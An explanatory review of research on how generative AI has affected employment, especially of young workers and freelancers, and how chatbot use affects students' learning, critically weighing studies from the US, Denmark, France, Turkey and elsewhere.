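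Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2025 analysis of the whole US workforce by Gimbel and co-authors at Yale's Budget Lab, which examined the mix of occupations and found no discernible break in employment trends since ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to about 1% of all jobs, which an economy-wide measure could easily miss. Young people's employment has also declined in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI do not account for the decline.

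### Graduates looking for work

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates should rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this for June, July and August 2026, using the monthly household survey that produces the official US unemployment rate. They chose the summer because new graduates enter the job market then, and they thought 2026 might be the first year firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

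TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports that 7.3% of graduates aged 22 to 25 were unemployed in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase over time. Recent graduates also did not fare significantly worse relative to older graduates or to people their own age without degrees.

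This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because three of the four earlier summers in the comparison also came after ChatGPT. The rate is a full percentage point higher than in 2022, the only summer before ChatGPT, although that was also an unusually strong year for job seekers. The unemployment rate also treats a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a coffee shop as employed. That person would be missing from an exposed occupation in payroll records, so both studies can be right.

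Other unemployment figures agree with Fairlie and Wu's. Unemployment in the most exposed occupations is rising, but no faster than in the least exposed, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the increase. Employ America, a research group, traces the decline in graduates' advantage to the 2010s, but its figures show that the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release. The gap between recent graduates' employment rate and that of all workers shrank by 0.6 percentage points between summer 2021 and the release, and by another percentage point in the year after.

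### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Frank and colleagues note that companies increasingly name AI as a reason for job cuts. Totals of these announcements reflect only the reasons employers give. Blaming AI for job cuts, as for hiring freezes, can make a chief executive look good. Critics call this practice "AI washing". Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has an interest in making this argument.

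A firm that sincerely attributes layoffs to AI may have handed the work to software, may expect to do so later, or may be cutting staff to pay for its spending on AI. AI has taken over the work of the people who left only in the first case. It is also unclear from an announcement whether the firm would have made the cuts without AI, since a firm with falling sales might have dismissed the same people anyway and given a different reason.

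Counts of layoffs can also understate AI's effect on jobs, because a company that leaves graduate posts unfilled has no layoffs to announce, and the payroll records show reduced hiring. The count could therefore stay near zero even if AI were closing off entry-level work, and a steep rise would not necessarily mean that AI had changed much.

Records of people who lost their jobs are more informative because researchers can use them to compare workers in jobs exposed to AI with other workers. Hyman and co-authors, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, made this comparison using California unemployment claims and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues found that California was one of the few states where the risk of unemployment in computing jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. They accept that timing alone cannot rule out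 AI as a contributor there.

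## Firms that adopted AI and the freelancers they hire

The American payroll records show which occupations young people are missing from, but not which employers use AI, so a bookkeeper counts as exposed to AI even at a firm that has banned chatbots. Some researchers have therefore identified firms that adopted AI and compared them with firms that employ the same kinds of people but have not adopted it.

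The two comparisons can give different answers about the same jobs, as in this invented example:

| Employment of young workers | Before ChatGPT | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs at firms that adopted AI | 100 | 90 |
| Exposed jobs at firms that did not | 100 | 90 |
| Unexposed jobs | 100 | 104 |

The difference between exposed and unexposed jobs is −14, but the difference between adopters and non-adopters is zero because employment fell equally at both. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI, such as higher interest rates, reduced employment across the whole occupation. But AI could also have produced these results if it reduced hiring at firms that don't use it, perhaps because they are waiting to see what it can do or are losing customers to rivals that have it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters cancels out anything that affects both equally, including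 any such effect of AI.

### Danish pay and hours after two years

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. Statistics Denmark can write to every Dane through an official digital mailbox, and in late 2024 it invited 115,000 accountants, journalists, software developers, support workers, teachers and others in 11 highly exposed occupations to answer questions about chatbots. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers, which the researchers linked to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

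Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and most of the workers in the study negotiate with their employers every year, so pay and employment could have changed in response to chatbots. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. Within an occupation, firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explained almost none of the difference in chatbot policy, so the researchers could compare fairly similar employers.

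Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but the whole difference predated ChatGPT's release. Compared with non-users at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged chatbots and about 4% more if they did not. Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found no further change in pay or hours after the release. Their pooled estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and their month-by-month estimates rule out effects larger than 3%.

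The effect on earnings was also near zero for daily users, early adopters and people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, though the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

American users report that AI saves them nearly 6% of their working hours. If Danish users saved a similar share and employers had passed on even half of it as higher pay, the study would have detected the increase. It detected none, but the time savings could still be real, because employers may keep the benefit or not know about it.

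### New tasks and new occupations

About 85% of users in the Danish survey said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. These are shares of people, not of hours, but they suggest that leisure at work doesn't account for most of the missing gains.

Chatbots also created new work. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks at workplaces that had taken no steps to introduce chatbots, compared with around 17% where employers promoted or provided them. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35% involved checking AI's output or compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the organisation. Many teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students'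 use of it.

Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work. The monthly estimates imply about four extra movers per 100 users by December 2024, if the movers worked full time. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may give people access to expertise they lack. They also acknowledge that the move may have led to the chatbot use, because people who have just started an unfamiliar job may find a chatbot especially useful. Their event study shows no difference between users and non-users before ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with both explanations.

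The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Only about 3 of those points came from entering better-paid occupations. People often change jobs to earn more, and these users were compared with the rest of the workforce rather than with people who changed occupation without a chatbot, so chatbots may not explain the difference. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average earnings of all users.

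### Young workers at firms that encourage chatbots

Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which suggests that firms' adoption of chatbots did not cause it. Total hours, hiring and departures also changed similarly at both groups of workplaces.

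Their estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment at these workplaces. They calculated that if the share had fallen by that much at all of the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbots, the overall share would have dropped by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. It actually dropped by about 0.6 points, from about 8%. Adoption therefore explains at most a quarter of the drop, and the central estimate is that it explains almost none.

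This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in young people's jobs, but it has several limits. Even where employers had done nothing to encourage chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged use and 93% where they also provided training and a company chatbot. The study therefore compares workplaces whose shares of users differ by 35 to 52 percentage points, and it rules out a 2% change in total hours across that gap. If effects grow in proportion to the share of users, this rules out only changes above about 4% to 6% for a workplace that goes from no users to all users.

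Firms also chose whether to encourage chatbots. Adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends beforehand, but firms that expect to grow may be more likely to adopt new tools, and their growth could hide the loss of jobs that AI replaced.

Any effect on non-adopters would also be missing. Humlum and Vestergaard think it must be small, because the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at 20%, and because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their pay. Both points are weaker for beginners. The 20% share covers workers of all ages and would barely change if only the youngest lost hours and earnings. The survey reached only people who had jobs, so it left out those employers never hired.

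### What another year of data changed

The records in that study end in December 2024, before AI agents spread. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a paper by economists at Denmark's central bank, follows a group of adopters for another year. It uses an official survey to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and tracks their payrolls month by month.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
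|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces encouraging chatbots by late 2024 | Firms first reporting AI use in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces not encouraging them | Firms reporting no AI use |
| End of data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Employment at adopters | No change, with effects above 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

The employment shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. At adopting firms, employment in AI-exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The drop was sharper among young graduates, but adoption did not affect wages.

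The two studies already disagree at the two-year point. They define adoption differently, and an average that includes large firms can easily hide an effect that exists only in small ones. The central bank's comparison group is also cleaner because it excludes firms that said they used AI.

However, Bonin and colleagues compared each firm with its own growth trend from 2021 and 2022, which is hard to project three years ahead. A firm that had grown by 6% a year and then slowed to 2% would be about 11% below its old path by the end of 2025, even without adopting AI. If firms that adopted AI had grown unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic, they had more room to slow down than other firms. That would produce the steadily widening gap that the researchers found. It would not obviously explain why exposed occupations suffered most, which is better evidence for an effect of AI. The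 researchers do not claim to have shown such an effect, since the same business strategy may determine both a firm's use of AI and its hiring.

Denmark is therefore no longer reliable evidence that firms adopting AI don't cut jobs. But the adopters that shrank employ too few people to affect national employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the link between industries' AI exposure and their employment decline to adoption. The rest arose because exposed industries have more firms that were shrinking anyway.

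### Job advertisements from 41 countries

Few countries can link surveys to payrolls as Denmark does, so researchers elsewhere infer AI adoption from indirect evidence. A company that advertises for someone to work with generative AI probably uses it, and the date of the advertisement suggests when the company started. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used this method on 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

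Job advertisements miss firms where staff have just started using a chatbot. They can also create a misleading link between AI and growth, because only companies that are hiring advertise AI jobs. If those jobs are mostly senior, adopters will appear to favour senior staff even if AI has changed nothing else. An earlier American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) has this problem. According to AI World, they identified adopters from advertisements for "AI integrators" and found that junior hiring slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, which is early for an effect of AI, while senior employment kept growing.

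Chandar and Klein Teeselink tried to separate the effect of AI from the effect of firms' own choices by using an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but affects its workforce in no other way. They studied the foreign affiliates of multinational companies, and their instrument was the parent company's adoption of AI. If a German engineering company adopts AI at its headquarters, for example, its Brazilian subsidiary is more likely to get the same tools, even if nothing has changed in the Brazilian market. The researchers can compare that subsidiary with a similar one whose parent has not adopted AI.

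Not every affiliate adopts AI when its parent does, so an instrument's raw effect, like an effect of exposure, has to be divided by the gap in adoption. This calculation fails if the parent's decision affects the affiliate other than through the affiliate's own adoption. For example, a head office that adopts AI may also be moving routine work from one country to another, and the estimate would then count the results of that move as effects of AI.

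Affiliates of firms that adopted AI reduced the junior share of their workforce relative to the comparison group. Over the five years to March 2026, senior employment rose 6.7%, junior employment fell 3% and the junior share fell 1.9 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026).

Most of that drop came from the growth in senior jobs. In a hypothetical company with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, a 3% fall would leave 29.1 juniors and a 6.7% rise would bring the seniors to 74.7, so the junior share would go from 30% to 28%. If only the senior jobs had changed, the share would still have fallen to 28.7%, so the seniors' growth accounts for about two-thirds of the change. The company would also have grown by almost 4%. The junior share can fall even when no junior loses a job, though the drop is often reported as if beginners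 had lost that many jobs.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence for overall employment growth suggestive. In a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, assigning European firms the adoption rates of similar American firms. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. Neither result supports the idea that firms that adopt AI are generally shrinking.

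Two papers from November 2026 likewise find that the losses fall on beginners. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that firms adopting AI coding tools cut entry-level hiring in jobs that involve a lot of code. They hired as many experienced people as before, but asked for more education and experience. The data could not show whether the people they turned down found similar jobs at smaller firms or at firms that adopted the tools later.

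*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures each listed American company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with the weekly volume of text that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The difference was significant only for non-senior jobs. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so some of the companies counted as exposed may hardly use agents.

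### Permanent contracts in France

In October 2026, the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that compares both occupations and firms. Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can do or assist with more of the work. But total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. The first result resembles the American payroll gap, and the second resembles Humlum and Vestergaard's finding.

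Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, turned this into a headline saying that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. The drop in new contracts doesn't show that jobs were destroyed, because Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. If a firm with 100 employees used to lose and replace 20 a year and now loses and replaces 14, it signs six fewer contracts but has just as many jobs. Young people looking for work still suffer, because there are fewer openings to apply for.

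Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. As in the United States, this overlap makes it hard to separate AI's effect from that of remote work, yet the headline presents AI as the established cause.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters will soon become harder. According to Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI at the start of 2026. The remaining third are increasingly unusual, which makes them a less reliable guide to what adopters would have done without AI.

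### Why freelancers feel it first

Employers can also use AI to buy less work from people outside the firm. Anthropic researchers interviewed 58 of the company's American business customers for a study published in November 2026. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they found very few domestic layoffs due to automation, but most companies were hiring less, and contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the interviews don't show how common these changes are.

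A freelance contract usually covers one well-defined piece of work, such as a logo or a translated manual, and a client who no longer needs such work can stop ordering it. An employee does many different tasks, so if a chatbot takes over a third of them, the employer can fill the time with other work, as Danish employers seem to have done. Cutting the job may mean notice periods, severance pay and unhappy colleagues, so many firms wait until someone leaves. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr also record each order as it happens, which lets researchers see a change within weeks.

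The first studies of these marketplaces appeared soon after ChatGPT, and Stevens (2026) reviews them in *Payrolls to Prompts*. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and earnings. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large falls in job postings for writing, coding and image creation. These findings were among the earliest signs that generative AI was replacing paid work, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the chatbots and image generators of that time.

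Translation is a fairly clear case of work that AI can replace, because a client can often paste the whole job into a chatbot. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, including translation and writing, fell by 20–50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or grew. That range covers several skills, not translation alone. Machine translation was widely used long before ChatGPT, so demand for translators is more likely than demand for most freelancers to have been falling already. A fall in postings also does not measure lost income exactly, because some clients now pay people to correct machine translations, and many translators get most of their work from agencies or regular customers.

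### From payrolls to prompts

Studies of freelance marketplaces can show that clients post fewer jobs, but not what they buy instead. Stevens, who works at Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, used its records to track what firms paid to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2021 to 2025. The sample consists of firms that paid freelance marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

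| Share of these firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

More than half of the firms that had paid a freelance marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. Every firm in the sample was a customer at the start, so the number of customers could only stay the same or fall, and many firms would have finished their projects and left even without AI. Total spending on the marketplaces did not begin to shrink until about the third quarter of 2024, well after ChatGPT's release.

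To isolate AI's effect, Stevens compared firms by how heavily they had relied on freelancers in early 2022. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and had raised the share that went to AI companies by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that the heaviest users replaced each dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI, a 20- to 25-fold saving. For firms that relied on freelancers somewhat less, the estimate is 30 cents of AI per dollar. The figures for the heaviest users are not quite consistent, since dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents and a 19-fold saving, while three cents would imply a 33-fold saving.

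These ratios don't measure what it would cost to have AI do a freelancer's job. The AI bill covers everything a firm uses these models for, including features in its own products. It leaves out AI from Google and Microsoft, and the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results. A firm may also have kept hiring the same freelancers directly, outside the marketplace.

A bigger problem is that Stevens grouped firms by their spending in the second quarter of 2022, which is also part of the baseline for measuring later changes. For example, a firm's freelance spending might swing between 20% and 80% of its budget from one project to the next. If it happens to be at 80% in that quarter, the firm counts as a heavy user, and a later return to its average of 50% looks like a cut of 30 points. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' spending may have been falling before ChatGPT, because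 they spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022. The drop after ChatGPT was larger and lasted longer, so AI probably explains some of it, but the estimate of 15 points is probably too high.

*Payrolls to Prompts* is nonetheless useful because it tracks spending by the firms that hire freelancers, which the earlier studies could not do. The same firms spent less on freelancers and more on AI. Some of the freelancers' work may have gone to employees who can now do it with a chatbot. Danish marketing staff, for instance, say their new tasks include using AI to write advertising copy and product descriptions. When employees take over such work, a freelancer loses a contract but the firm's payroll doesn't change.

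## AI in schools and its effect on learning

Teachers usually set essays so that students learn something by writing them. Results in education therefore depend heavily on whether researchers test students while they have the chatbot or after taking it away.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

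The trial took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then everyone sat a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups, which had different help during practice:

- No AI: students had their notes and textbook.
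- Ordinary chatbot: students also had a laptop with GPT-4, which usually gave them the answer if they asked for it.
- Tutor version: students had the same model with longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the instructions told the model to give hints but never the full solution.

The table uses estimates from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study.

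| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the group without AI.

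Practice scores and exam scores move in opposite directions because students have the chatbot's help only during practice. Copying an answer raises a student's practice score, but the student misses the practice that would have raised the exam score.

Bastani and colleagues found good evidence that students were copying answers. The most common message to the ordinary chatbot was a request for the answer, and GPT-4 got the answer right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no sign that its faulty reasoning hurt them on the matching exam problem, as it should have if they had been studying that reasoning. Students also failed to catch simple arithmetic errors that they could easily have corrected.

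The harm came from copying, so the result should still apply to today's models. They make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a chatbot that is nearly always right gives students even less reason to do the work themselves.

Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. Surveys in which students say AI helps them learn are therefore weak evidence that it does.

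Students took the exam minutes after practicing, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered a month later. The evidence for AI tutoring is also weaker than the tutor version's practice scores suggest, because students learned no more from it than from a textbook, even though teachers had prepared material for every problem.

### What a standard deviation means

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually convert results into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. In the Turkish exam, one standard deviation was 27.7 points out of 100. The ordinary chatbot lowered the average score by 5.4 points, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move a student from outscoring 50 of every 100 classmates to outscoring 42.

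The Turkish loss is large for a few hours of practice. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.04 to 0.35, so the harm could be anything from slight to serious.

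On the same scale, the tutor version raised practice scores by 1.26 standard deviations, which on its own would suggest one of the most successful teaching methods ever tested, but it lowered exam scores by 0.01.

### What the comparison group received

Several trials have found that AI helped students learn. How much of the gain was due to the AI depends on what the comparison group did instead.

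In Nigeria, De Simone and co-authors evaluated a World Bank programme in which teachers guided students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. After six weeks, the students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on English alone. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, and the trial had no group that got the sessions and the teacher without the chatbot. The results therefore show that the programme worked, but they can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the teacher's guidance and the extra hours of English.

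A Harvard physics trial by Kestin and co-authors compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems together in class instead of listening to a lecture. Active learning usually teaches more than lecturing does, which made this a hard test for the tutor. Each of the 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor, in an order that depended on their group. They learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, typically in less time, so extra teaching time cannot explain the difference. But the instructors had written detailed solutions for the tutor to follow, and students at home could go at their own pace, which might have helped even without a chatbot. Students were also tested straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure whether the gains lasted.

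*LLM Support for Tutors* describes Tutor CoPilot, a tool that Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford built for human tutors rather than students. It uses GPT-4 to suggest hints, explanations and questions to people who tutor online. Both groups of students had human tutors, and only the tutors' access to the tool differed, so this is the cleanest comparison of the three. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, as summarised in Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*, reports that pass rates rose 9 points when tutors with little experience had AI support, and rose less when experienced tutors had it. Customer-support workers showed the same pattern, with the least skilled gaining most.

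Hamsa Bastani and Angel Chung tested an AI tutor in a high-school programming course and found that adapting the order of practice problems to each student produced a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, this may correspond to six to nine months of learning. Both groups in the trial used the same AI tutor, so it did not test whether having an AI tutor is better than having none.

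*StudentBench* (2026) used newer models and compared three groups of students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate courses. Over two months in summer 2026, one group had an AI tutor, one had a human tutor on a live video call and one had no tutor. The researchers found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, having decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.25 standard deviations would count as equivalent. That margin is larger than the whole loss in the Turkish trial, so AI tutoring could be noticeably worse than human tutoring and still count as equivalent. Even so, a low-cost tutor that is nearly as effective as a human one is valuable to students who would otherwise have no tutor.

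### When instructors design the AI

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, let university instructors decide how to use AI. It covered 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting, with 7,200 students in total. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce AI either immediately or a term later. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with more questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed simulated managers. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

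Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare exam scores with those from earlier years of the same class. They counted only exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper under supervision. Classes with the new tools gained 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Attendance, other signs of engagement and students' ratings of their courses did not change.

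This trial is the best evidence so far that AI can improve learning over a full term, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Although thousands of students took part, the trial randomized whole classes, and the learning estimate uses only 44 class-terms from the experiment. When Li and colleagues gave each class equal weight, the lower end of the interval was 0.02. Instructors in the AI group also got technical support and spent time rethinking their courses, which may explain some of the gain. The trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of tool worked.

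The result from Li and colleagues conflicts less with the earlier negative studies than their paper suggests. The harm in Turkey came from a chatbot that gave answers on request, while most of the instructors in Li's study deliberately built tools that did not. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish trial with a third colleague, also co-wrote the Li paper.

Giving teachers AI doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper by Sungu and others, reports on a trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey, according to FutureEd. Sungu suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the material was not good enough. The university instructors, by contrast, had adapted their tools to one course and kept refining them. Time saved on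 preparation, such as the 31% reduction among science teachers in England that the OECD also cites, is therefore a poor guide to whether pupils benefit.

### An ordinary chatbot and 35 minutes

Most students use whatever chatbot is on their phone rather than one a teacher designed for them. Contractor and Reyes studied this kind of use in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, which in practice meant GPT-4o. All the students then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

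Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test than students who could not, and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second result just missed statistical significance. Both groups studied for equally long, so the gain did not come from extra time. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

Part of the first gain came from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit afterwards that they had cheated on the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 when Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted cheating. Nobody cheated in the second session.

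In the chat records, about 61% of users had the AI explain things, 9% had it do the writing, and 27% did both. Those who had it do the writing handed in much better essays than the comparison group, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the comparison group's. This fits the Turkish result, but that group had only about seven students, who chose to work that way and may have cared less about the subject.

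Trials that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which all learners used the same AI, but some got written guidance, an instruction to take notes, or a version that withheld answers. These changes raised later test scores in four of the trials, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but did not improve their exam results. Designing the tool or the task to make students think seems to help, but just advising them may not be enough.

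### Learning to program with an assistant

AI coding tools raise developers' output, but that does not show whether people who start out with these tools still learn to program. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which sells such tools and so had no commercial reason to want the study's result.

In one experiment, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, attempted two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Half could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write the complete solution on request. All the engineers knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to work as fast as possible.

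The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

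The loss was 0.74 standard deviations, nearly four times the loss in Turkey. Because the trial had so few participants, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The evidence that there was a loss is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
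|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But the 86% is an average of two people, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Everyone took the quiz within minutes of finishing, so the trial cannot show whether the engineers with AI would have caught up after using Trio for a month.

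*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for the top international student contests, where AI is banned. Perhaps the best programmers use AI in ways that teach them something. AI may not have caused the slower improvement, since users who were losing interest in practising might have turned to it.

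### What students do outside experiments

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in member countries used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, while 14% never or almost never used them for any of the schoolwork the survey asked about. The share who never or almost never used chatbots for this work was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

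The Star's headline refers to a gap in science scores. Students who did not use AI to summarise texts, do research or draft assignments scored about 20 points higher than those who did, a difference the OECD equates to roughly a year of schooling. Readers could easily conclude that using AI had set students back by a year.

A gap like this can appear even if AI has no effect. For example, a group of students might include 50 confident readers who each score 508 and 50 struggling readers who each score 460. If 20 of the confident readers and 40 of the struggling readers use AI to summarise texts, non-users will average 496 and users 476. The 20-point gap arises only because struggling readers have more use for summaries and so are more likely to use AI.

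The detailed results also suggest that AI use does not steadily lower scores. In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students who used AI for summaries or research between once a month and twice a week outscored those who did so at most twice a year. Students who used AI weekly to help them learn in general scored about the same as non-users. The OECD warns that these patterns may reflect who uses AI and how. Family wealth does not explain the gap, since students who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower.

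*PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. It found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Contractor and Reyes cite a similar result from a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and co-authors. The losses in exam scores were mostly among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well as those students.

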